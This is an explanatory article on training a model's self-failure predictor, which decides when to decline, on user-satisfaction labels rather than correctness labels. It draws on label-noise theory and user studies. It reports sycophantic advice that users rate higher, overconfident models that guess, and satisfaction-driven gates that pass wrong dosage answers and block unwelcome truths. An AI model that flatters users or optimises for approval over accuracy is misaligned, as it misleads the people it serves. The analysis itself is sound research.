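# Training a model to predict its own failures from user satisfaction instead of correctness

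## Predicting one's own failure, and the two labels it can be trained on

An AI system can decline a request because it predicts that its answer will be wrong. To do this, it needs a self-failure predictor, which estimates whether the system will fail on a given request. The predictor may be a separate program or part of the answering model itself. Developers train it on past requests, each labelled a success or a failure. The labels can come from checking whether the answers were correct or from recording whether they satisfied users. A predictor trained on user satisfaction estimates the chance that an answer will please the user, which can differ from the chance that it is correct. No published experiment appears to have trained one language model's predictor on each kind of label and compared the two, so the evidence on the difference comes from related research.

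### From request to refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant what year a footbridge in a small town opened. The assistant's language model drafts an answer, "1931". The predictor takes the question and the draft as input and outputs a 70% chance that the draft is wrong, and so a 30% chance that it is right. A rule called the gate then compares this score with a threshold. If the developers require at least a 60% chance of success, the gate blocks the draft and the user sees "I can't help with this" instead. A gate can also replace the draft with a clarifying question or send no reply.

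*Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models* (Streeter, 2018) gives the rule for any prediction model p: return p(x) if q̂(x) ≥ t, and otherwise return "don't know". Here x is the input, q̂ is a second model trained to estimate how accurate p's output will be, and t is the threshold. If a right answer gains R points, a wrong one loses L and declining scores zero, then t should be L/(R + L), because answering scores better on average than declining when the probability of success is above that value. The threshold is 50% when L equals R, 80% when L is four times R, and zero when L is zero, in which case the system should always answer.

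An assistant may also say "I can't help with this" because a rule forbids the request. If it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may still be able to. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes between abstaining because of low confidence (a capability decline) and refusing because a policy rules out the natural answer (a policy refusal). Only capability declines are relevant to a self-failure predictor. The distinction also matters for training data, since a user's annoyance at a policy refusal carries no information about what the system can do.

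A predictor can use the request alone, which lets the system decline before generating an answer, or it can use both the request and a draft answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, calls the first quantity P(IK), the probability that "I know", and the second P(True), the probability that a particular proposed answer is true. Either predictor can be an extra numerical output attached to the model. The prediction can also be implicit in the model's ordinary behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who trained assistants to refuse the questions they could not answer correctly. Such a model gives no score, but it must still distinguish the questions it will get right from the rest.

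### Two labels, and two ways to grade a predictor

A correctness label records the result of checking an answer against the truth, a test or a reference. A satisfaction label records the user's reaction, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion, a complaint or a repeated request. For a request x, c(x) is the probability that the system's answer is correct, and s(x) is the probability that the user is satisfied with it. A correctness label gives one sample for estimating c(x), and a satisfaction label gives one for estimating s(x).

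Human judgments can supply either kind of label. Annotator feedback comes from paid raters who follow guidelines, while user feedback comes from people using the product. An annotator who compares a solution with a reference and marks the first mistake produces a correctness label, but one who picks the nicer of two answers produces something much closer to a satisfaction label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such preferences to train a reward model, which predicts human approval, and then train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is not a self-failure predictor, but both give a numerical estimate of how well an answer will be received.

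The research often uses two measures, calibration and AUC. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the requests it scores at 70% turn out well. The outcome has to be specified, because a predictor can be calibrated for satisfaction but badly miscalibrated for correctness. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen request the system got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen request it got wrong. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would make a calibrated predictor miscalibrated but wouldn't change its AUC, because the scores would stay in the same order.

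### What correctness labels taught the early predictors

To make labels for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had a model write 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and compared each answer with the key. If 20 of the 30 matched, the question went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". Training on this mixture pushes the predictor's output for that question towards two thirds, which estimates c(x) for this model.

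The predictor attached to the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.864 on trivia questions held back from training and was very well calibrated on them. Its AUC was less consistent on other kinds of tasks.

| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
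| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor's calibration generalized to new tasks less well than its ranking did. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to everything, so an ordinary threshold would have blocked many completions that the model could get right. Adding the other tasks to the training data fixed this. A predictor therefore needs training labels from the kind of request it will receive in use.

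Such a predictor might also mostly estimate how hard a question is for anyone, rather than for its own model in particular. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size but different training data, using only questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The predictor therefore carries information about its own model, but the gap is only about six points. It also responded sensibly to context. Its score for an obscure question about a state rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant encyclopaedia article was placed before the question.

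Nearly all of this work used models trained only to continue text. In a brief check of an RLHF-trained model, its probabilities for multiple-choice options looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to how sharply the model concentrates them largely fixed the problem. The paper warns that heavier training might do damage that this kind of adjustment can't undo.

A DeepMind result from the same year shows how much a gate can reduce errors. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models to score worked solutions to school maths problems. They called these "reward models", but the labels recorded correctness, not approval. Their strongest systems got between 12.7% and 14.1% of final answers wrong when they answered every problem. Allowing abstention on 30% of the problems reduced the error rate to 2.7%.

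### How well recent models predict their own success

The models in both of those experiments were far weaker than today's, but greater ability has not consistently improved self-prediction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before any attempt. The newest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

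In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, with tasks selected so that the model could do half of them. Each success paid $1 and each failure cost $1, so a model should accept a contract when its chance of success is above one half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate however often it failed, and its expected profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. It earned more because it declined more, not because it had become better at ranking the tasks. Across the models, the decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. The fault was therefore in the predictions, and a better threshold rule would not have fixed it.

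Those models had no special training for this task. Training on correctness labels improves the predictions a good deal. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. The label came from five checked attempts at each problem. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They scored the choices by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights both options equally, so a model that always chooses to solve does badly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded choices matching the label raised the maths score from 0.53 to 0.80 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 0.51 to 0.80 for one with 4 billion. Science gains were smaller, with the larger model rising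 from 0.42 to 0.64. On maths, this predictor, which uses only the request, slightly beat a check for agreement among five complete answers, which scored 0.78 and takes far more compute.

Training a model to predict its own failures can also make it worse at the task itself. When Yang and colleagues simply taught the models to reproduce the labels, the models kept on average only about a third of their original maths performance, so the labels no longer matched their ability. Reinforcement learning avoided this loss.

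The old doubt about difficulty and self-knowledge also remains. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that current models predict their own behaviour measurably but far from perfectly, and that training helps. Its tests of transfer between models suggest that training improves prediction of behaviour, but provide no direct evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal workings. That may be enough for a gate, which requires a good forecast regardless of how the model produces it.

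### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual questions to measure how often models guess. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The October figures in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it answered roughly one in twenty of all the questions wrong.

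These rates depend on both the predictor and the gate. A model that declined everything would score zero, and the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rates also don't show which training signal produced the guessing. Training to please users is one possible cause. Training on correctness is another, if it gives no credit for declining and no penalty for a wrong answer. The threshold L/(R + L) is then zero, and guessing is the best policy. Ravikumar points out that a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average under the usual scoring, against 0 for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about earlier tests when it introduced its own. Training on correctness labels prevents this problem only if it also penalizes mistakes, or if the labels train a predictor and not just the answers.

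### Why developers turn to satisfaction

Collecting correctness labels always takes resources. TriviaQA and school maths come with answer keys, and code often comes with tests, but even there Yang and colleagues needed five attempts per problem and Kadavath and colleagues needed thirty. Labelling takes more resources when there is no answer key. Uesato and colleagues used only one dataset because recruiting annotators who can judge the reasoning has a large upfront cost. They ended up with labels for 1,560 solutions after dropping about a fifth of the data because of disagreements and ambiguous problems.

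A product with many users generates reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a retyped request, as a by-product. Once logging is in place, each additional reaction costs almost nothing to collect, and the supply grows with use. The reactions also come from requests people actually send, which is an advantage because a predictor trained on trivia did badly on stories. They keep arriving after each update to the model, when older labels may be out of date. They are also available for requests that can't have an answer key, such as a condolence letter or a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, where the user's reaction is arguably the best evidence of success.

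The user who asked about the footbridge, however, presumably did not know the year, so a thumbs-up for "1931" records only that the answer looked fine to them.

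## What the predictor converges to when the label is satisfaction

Suppose 100 people ask a chat assistant when a local bridge opened, and the predictor cannot tell their requests apart. The assistant answers 70 of them correctly. Of those 70 people, 63 are satisfied, as are 9 of the 30 who get a wrong answer. A predictor trained on correctness labels should score these requests at 0.70, while one trained on satisfaction labels should score them at 0.72, because 72 people were satisfied. The scores are close only because of the numbers invented for this example. In general, the difference depends on how users react to right and wrong answers.

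### Why training leads to the satisfaction rate

Training adjusts the predictor to minimize a loss, which is a penalty for the distance between the score q and the label y. Here y is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. With squared error the penalty is (y − q)². If a fraction s of users are satisfied, the average penalty is

s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q².

The slope of this expression in q is 2(q − s), so the penalty falls until q reaches s and rises after that. Cross-entropy, another common loss, is −log q for a satisfied user and −log(1 − q) for a dissatisfied one. Its average has slope (q − s)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero only at q = s. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) relies on the general result that, under either loss, the true conditional probability of the label uniquely minimizes the average loss.

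The argument does not depend on what the label means. The predictor converges to c(x) when trained on correctness labels and to s(x) when trained on satisfaction labels. If developers logged whether it was raining and used that as the label, the predictor would converge to the probability of rain.

A real predictor only approaches this limit, since it has finite data and a limited form. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that minimizing a proper loss within a restricted family of models may not even produce a calibrated predictor. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues trained a predictor on whether programmers accepted code suggestions from GitHub Copilot, using data on 535 programmers and about 169,000 suggestions. On programmers outside the training set, the predictor had an AUC of 0.78 for acceptance and an average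 calibration error of 0.10. More data and a better model would bring its score closer to the probability of acceptance, which may not be close to the probability that the code is right.

### The gap between the two scores

A satisfied user has received either a right answer or a wrong one. Let a(x) be the probability that the user is satisfied given a correct answer, and b(x) the probability that the user is satisfied given a wrong one. Then

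s(x) = a(x)c(x) + b(x)(1 − c(x)),

and subtracting c(x) from both sides gives

s(x) − c(x) = b(x)(1 − c(x)) − (1 − a(x))c(x).

The term b(1 − c) is the share of requests where the answer is wrong and the user doesn't notice or doesn't mind. The term (1 − a)c is the share where the answer is right and the user is unhappy anyway, perhaps because it was too long or bad news. For the bridge questions these shares are 9% and 7%, a difference of two percentage points.

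Failures that users accept and successes that they dislike can cancel out in the average even when both are common. If each makes up 20% of requests, the overall satisfaction rate equals the overall accuracy. The predictor's average score then looks right, although 40% of its training labels are wrong about whether the model succeeded.

### When users react the same way to every request

Suppose a and b are the same for all requests, and a is larger than b. The formula becomes s = b + (a − b)c, a straight line that rises with c. A request with a higher chance of a correct answer therefore always gets a higher score, and the predictor ranks requests exactly as a correctness-trained one would. The scores themselves are squeezed. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 they run from 0.3 for a request the system always gets wrong to 0.9 for one it always gets right. Solving for c undoes the squeeze:

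c = (s − b)/(a − b).

For the bridge questions this gives (0.72 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.7, the true accuracy.

A developer who skips this step will let through or block the wrong requests. A threshold of 0.6 applied to s lets through every request with c of at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.95, which might suit a product where mistakes have serious consequences, would block every request, because s cannot exceed 0.9.

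Statisticians have long studied this setting as label noise, treating the observed label as a corrupted copy of the true one. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), analysed noise whose rate depends only on the true class. In the notation used here, a fraction 1 − a of the successes turn into failures and a fraction b of the failures turn into successes. They required these fractions to sum to less than one, which is equivalent to a > b. Under this condition, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the true ones only in its threshold. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) draws the same conclusion about ranking, that a model can learn the best scoring function directly from the noisy labels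 and only the threshold is hard to find.

Calculating c, the probability that an answer is correct, from the satisfaction rate requires a and b, the probabilities that a correct answer and a wrong answer satisfy the user. Satisfaction labels alone don't reveal a and b. A satisfaction rate of 0.72 fits a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and c = 0.7, but also a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 0.55. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most correction methods need the label error rates (here 1 − a and b), which earlier work either assumed or estimated using clean labels, repeated noisy labels or further assumptions. For a chat product, the obvious method is to have staff check a sample of rated answers and count how many of the right ones and how many of the wrong ones satisfied the user. This requires some correctness labels, but far fewer than training a predictor on them would.

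The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by a − b. For a request with c = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, estimating c to a given precision takes about 2.7 times as many satisfaction labels as correctness labels, even if the developer knows a and b exactly. If b rises to 0.8, it takes about 54 times as many.

### When right and wrong answers please equally

If a(x) = b(x), the formula reduces to s(x) = b(x), and c(x) drops out. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, make the same observation about label noise and exclude this case by assumption because it leaves nothing to learn from. This case plausibly describes the bridge questions if users have no way to check a date, and collecting more of their reactions would not help. The predictor may still be perfectly calibrated for satisfaction, and if people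 enjoy answers about bridges more than answers about tax, it will rank those requests correctly by enjoyment.

The difference a − b also governs what happens when noisy labels train the answering model itself. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write Python, and deliberately corrupted the verdicts on its programs. They varied J, the rate at which correct programs earned a reward minus the rate at which incorrect ones did. The model's accuracy improved when J was above zero and got worse when J was below zero, as their theory predicted. In the theory, noise that leaves J positive mainly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the structure of the errors matters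 more than their rate. One model in their survey reached 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 76% without noise, but another model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Random label noise harms a gate more than it harms an answering model. An answering model only has to learn which kind of answer earns more reward, and random flips don't change that. A gate compares the predictor's score with a fixed threshold, so it also depends on the score's actual value. If 40% of labels flip at random, a correct answer is labeled satisfactory with probability a = 0.6 and a wrong one with probability b = 0.4. All scores then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a threshold of 0.6 blocks every request except those the system is certain to get right.

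### When reactions depend on the request

Users can check some answers easily and others not at all, and they welcome some truths more than others. So a and b should vary from request to request, which can change the order of the scores. The table shows an invented example with an answering threshold of 0.6.

| Request | c | a | b | s | Gate using s | Gate using c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question the user cannot check | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | answers | declines |
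| Code the user runs at once | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | answers | answers |
| Unwelcome truth | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.515 | declines | answers |

The dosage answer is wrong more than half the time, but 85% of the people who get a wrong one are satisfied, so it gets the highest score. When people whose savings won't last through retirement ask whether they will, the answer is correct 95% of the time, but half the people who hear the correct answer are unhappy, so its score falls below the threshold. The satisfaction gate therefore gives out the dosage answer and withholds the financial one, while a correctness gate does the opposite. The two gates agree on the code, where running the program exposes most failures.

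Suppose 100 requests of each kind arrive. Both gates answer 200 and decline 100, so they look equally cautious. The satisfaction gate gives 85 wrong answers, and about 43 of the 200 users who get answers are dissatisfied. The correctness gate gives 30 wrong answers, but about 79 of the 200 are dissatisfied. A team that judged the gates by user ratings would pick the satisfaction gate, which makes nearly three times as many errors.

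Across these 300 requests, the satisfaction predictor's AUC for satisfaction is 0.69, counting tied scores as half. Its AUC for correctness is 0.21, well below chance, because the order is exactly reversed.

The gate also responds oddly to changes in the answering model. For the dosage question, s = 0.85 + 0.05c, so the score never drops below 0.85, and the gate would let the answers through even if all of them were wrong. For the unwelcome truth, s = 0.8 − 0.3c, so a more accurate model gets a lower score. If the model became right only half the time, the score would rise to 0.65 and the gate would start letting its answers through.

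### Why a new threshold or more data does not fix the order

When a and b are constant, moving the threshold is enough. When they vary, each request needs its own threshold. To answer only when c is at least t, a gate that uses s should answer when s(x) ≥ b(x) + t(a(x) − b(x)), provided a(x) > b(x). With t = 0.6, the threshold is 0.88 for the dosage question and 0.58 for the code. For the unwelcome truth, a is smaller than b, so the inequality reverses and the gate should answer when s is at most 0.62. For the dosage question, s is only 0.01 below the threshold, so a small error in a or b could make the gate answer it.

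Menon and colleagues show that the problem arises even with much milder noise. Suppose that on any given case a "right" label is as likely to be flipped as a "wrong" one, but the flip rate f(x) differs between cases. The correct threshold for the noisy probability is then t + f(x)(1 − 2t), which is the same for all cases only if t is one half, meaning a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

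They also give conditions under which case-dependent noise preserves the ranking. Label flips must be most common for the most uncertain cases, and (1 − a) − b must not grow as c grows. This might describe paid annotators sorting handwritten digits, who make most of their mistakes on badly written ones. In an experiment that imitated such annotators, the paper's algorithm told sixes from sevens with 88% accuracy after 39% of the training labels had been flipped. User satisfaction seems unlikely to meet the conditions, because what users fail to notice depends on what they can check, which has no fixed relation to how often the model is right. In the invented example, (1 − a) − b rises from −0.75 for the dosage question to 0 for the code, and their ranking reverses.

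More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that part of the error under such noise is irreducible, and conclude that learning is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise* (2024), trace the problem to cases where the best guess at the noisy label differs from the best guess at the true one. If these make up 20% of all cases in a two-class problem, no method trained only on noisy labels can guarantee an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Noise does surprisingly little harm when the true class remains the most common label for each case. In a ten-class problem that meets this condition, ignoring the noise can eventually give the best possible accuracy with up to 90% of the labels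 wrong.

The label-noise literature treats the true label as the target and everything else as corruption. That works when a request has a correct answer, such as a dosage or a date, but a request like the condolence letter may have no c(x) to recover.

### What the predictor can learn from the draft

A predictor that sees the draft as well as the request can use any feature of the draft that correlates with satisfaction. When Mozannar and colleagues removed all information about the code suggestion from their predictor's inputs, its AUC for acceptance fell from 0.78 to 0.63. Some of that difference presumably came from signs that the code was right, but users also react to a draft's length, format and tone.

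To test the effect of length, they took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had an acceptance predictor score the fragments, all of which were beginnings of correct programs. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token, such as "return". A short fragment gives the programmer less to object to. Copilot may also have shown mostly short suggestions in the training data, which would explain part of the effect.

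Tone could work the same way. Suppose half the drafts for the dosage question are confident and half are hedged, and both kinds are right 40% of the time. Confident drafts please 95% of users and hedged ones please 79%, which averages to the 0.87 in the table. A predictor that can detect tone will learn the two separate rates. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate passes the confident drafts and blocks the hedged ones, though both kinds are equally likely to be wrong.

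*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) formalises this point for models that predict a proxy, such as arrest, in place of the outcome of interest, such as crime. Adding a feature generally improves prediction of the proxy. It makes prediction of the true outcome worse if, with the other features held fixed, the feature goes up with the proxy but goes down with the true outcome or has no relation to it. (The proof for a single feature assumes that its effect on the prediction is linear.) Their example is a person's neighbourhood, which affects the chance of arrest through policing even if it has little effect on behaviour. A confident tone meets the condition if it pleases users and is unrelated to accuracy. If the model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, ignoring tone discards evidence about whether the answer is correct.

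Satisfaction also depends on the user's situation. In a smaller study, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review recordings of their own work and label what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. Their main predictor did not have these labels, but it used the programmer's last five actions. A gate built on such features can show a suggestion to one person and hide the same suggestion from another who has just rejected several, even though the code is just as likely to be correct.

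### Who leaves a rating

We have assumed so far that every user leaves a label, but in practice few people press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and those who do are not a random sample. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the same problem in medicine, where sick people enter the records only if they see a doctor, which depends on their finances and how bad their symptoms are.

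A predictor trained only on rated answers converges to the satisfaction rate among raters. Suppose 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The score for the unwelcome truth then falls from 0.515 to about 0.18, the code from 0.70 to 0.32, and the dosage question from 0.87 to 0.57. Their order stays the same, but a gate with a threshold of 0.6 now declines all three. The order can also change if the rating rate varies by type of request, for example because people rarely stop to rate answers while programming.

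Developers can instead count silence as satisfaction and treat only complaints as failures. With the same 5% complaint rate, the unwelcome truth then scores 0.98 and the gate lets the model answer everything. So the same user opinions produce a score of 0.18 or 0.98, depending on how developers count the people who said nothing. Collecting more ratings in the same way makes either score more precise but no closer to 0.515.

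### What nobody learns after a decline

When a gate declines, the user never sees the draft and so can't react to it. This is a selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and an older medical version to 1983. In the medical version, doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, which biases estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is. Lenders have the same problem, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains, because they find out whether an applicant defaults only if they approved the loan and the applicant took it.

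The predictor has to extrapolate from the answered requests to the declined ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that this extrapolation may be wrong and that nobody can measure its accuracy on the unlabelled cases. Comparing an old predictor with a new one doesn't help much, because the logs contain only requests the old gate let through. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having evaluation data that come from the decision system one wants to improve.

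When a score is too high, the system answers, some users complain, and later training lowers the score. But a score that is too low doesn't get corrected, because the gate blocks the answer and users have nothing to rate. Suppose the system used to get half of the code requests right, which gives s = 0.50, so the gate blocks them. If a model update then raises accuracy to 75%, the score should rise to 0.70, but it doesn't because users no longer see any code and there are no new labels to reflect the improvement.

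A satisfaction label exists only if a user sees the answer, so a blocked draft gets none. Correctness labels suffer much less from this problem, because a developer can keep the blocked draft, or generate one afterwards, and check it against a test or a reference without showing it to anyone. Kadavath and colleagues labelled their trivia questions this way, from answers that no user had asked for.

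Developers can get satisfaction labels for requests the system would decline only by answering some of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers exact results under two assumptions: that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A gate with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption, because requests that score below the threshold are never answered. Answering a random 2% of those requests would satisfy the assumption, but some users would get answers that the system predicts will fail.

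## How users rate wrong answers, and how they rate being turned away

The difference between a predictor trained on satisfaction and one trained on correctness depends on how often right and wrong answers please people. The figures used for this so far were invented, but human studies give a rough idea of the real ones. The most relevant study is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 adults in the United States rated right answers, wrong answers and, in most groups, responses saying the AI was unable to answer.

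Each participant rated replies to 18 general questions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one for each question, so that the two would differ little in topic and format. One group always got an answer. The others saw "I'm unable to answer that question" two or four times, either alone or with a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

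| What the participant saw | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.75 to 3.78 |
| Wrong answer | 2.97 to 3.09 |
| Decline with a reason, 2 replies in 18 | 1.91 |
| Decline with a reason, 4 replies in 18 | 1.41 |
| Decline without a reason | 1.23 to 1.24 |

Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, at about 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.9, but were still much more satisfied with a doubtful answer than with none. Yet when asked at the end whether they would rather get some answer than no answer at all, they gave an average response of 3.0, exactly neutral.

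Based on these averages, the expected rating for answering is roughly 3.0 + 0.75c, where c is the probability that the system is right. Even when c is zero, this is more than a point above the highest-rated way of declining. A gate set to maximize the average rating would therefore let the system answer every request, including those it always gets wrong. In Streeter's rule, the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than declining, but these users rated wrong answers higher than declines.

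The experiment probably overstates the appeal of wrong answers in some settings. Participants were not asking their own questions, they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and nothing happened later to reveal one. Someone who had followed bad medical advice might well wish the system had declined to answer.

### Why wrong answers get past readers

Nahar and colleagues used deliberately wrong answers, which may be easier or harder to notice than a model's natural mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied natural mistakes in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

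Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they were a better guide to the models' mistakes than labels from these readers would have been. The questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, and people are likely to ask a model about questions they find hard. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

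In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, and their judgments became more accurate when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability.

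A well-placed hedge therefore helps the reader, but it may lower the system's rating. Steyvers and colleagues asked about belief, not satisfaction. Nahar and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between satisfaction and how confident the AI seemed. This doesn't prove that sounding confident causes satisfaction, since right answers also sounded more confident, but the correlation was still 0.51 among wrong answers alone.

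Citations can also make an answer look better than it is. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from models that search the web and voted for the one they preferred. Presumably, few of them opened the links. In a statistical model of the votes, where a positive weight means more votes, irrelevant citations had nearly the same weight (0.27) as citations that supported the claim next to them (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

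The users in *SciArena* (2025), who voted on answers about scientific literature, were more careful. They clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and length had less weight in their votes (0.14) than in Search Arena (0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analyzed the SciArena votes and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in their variety raised it by 1.8. A feature such as citations can therefore raise satisfaction in one group of users and lower it in another, so a predictor trained on one group's votes would apply the wrong pattern to the other.

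### When people prefer the wrong answer

In all these studies, right answers did at least as well as wrong ones, but wrong answers can do better when the subject is personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, which here means affirming a user's actions whether or not they deserve it. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, followed by AI advice that sided with either the writer or the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight rounds.

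In both experiments, participants rated the affirming advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model that gave it more, and were more willing to use it again. A crowd's verdict on a quarrel isn't definitive, but if we treat it as the right answer in the first experiment, wrong advice pleased participants more than right advice. The invented retirement question has the same pattern, with b(x) greater than a(x).

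People who discussed their own conflicts with the affirming model also rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who used the other model, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Users who become more certain that they were right are presumably less likely to report later that the advice was bad.

### What complaints reveal and what silence hides

Deployed products rarely ask people to rate each answer carefully, so developers look for reactions in the conversation. For *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations from a public log of chats with 25 models and found explicit feedback in 77 of them. Across 101 separate reactions, users repeated or rephrased the request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, told the model it was wrong 31 times and responded positively 9 times.

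These counts measure how often users react, but not how many errors they leave without comment. To measure that, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot in which earlier researchers had marked the errors. The conversations contained 48 errors and only 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece concerned a different error, users let 37 errors, or 77%, pass without comment. A developer who counts silence as satisfaction would label all of those as successes. The rate may be different now, since users gave feedback more than twice as often in the newer log and today's models make different mistakes.

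Reactions are also hard to interpret. A user may rephrase a request because the answer was wrong, because the first wording was unclear or because the model refused. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines unclear prompts and refusals as alternative causes of negative feedback, and describes such feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal". Researchers also disagree about which reactions are negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count requests for clarification as mildly negative. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that follow-up questions can be a sign of satisfaction, because accurate information has made the user curious. An inaccurate answer could make the user just as curious.

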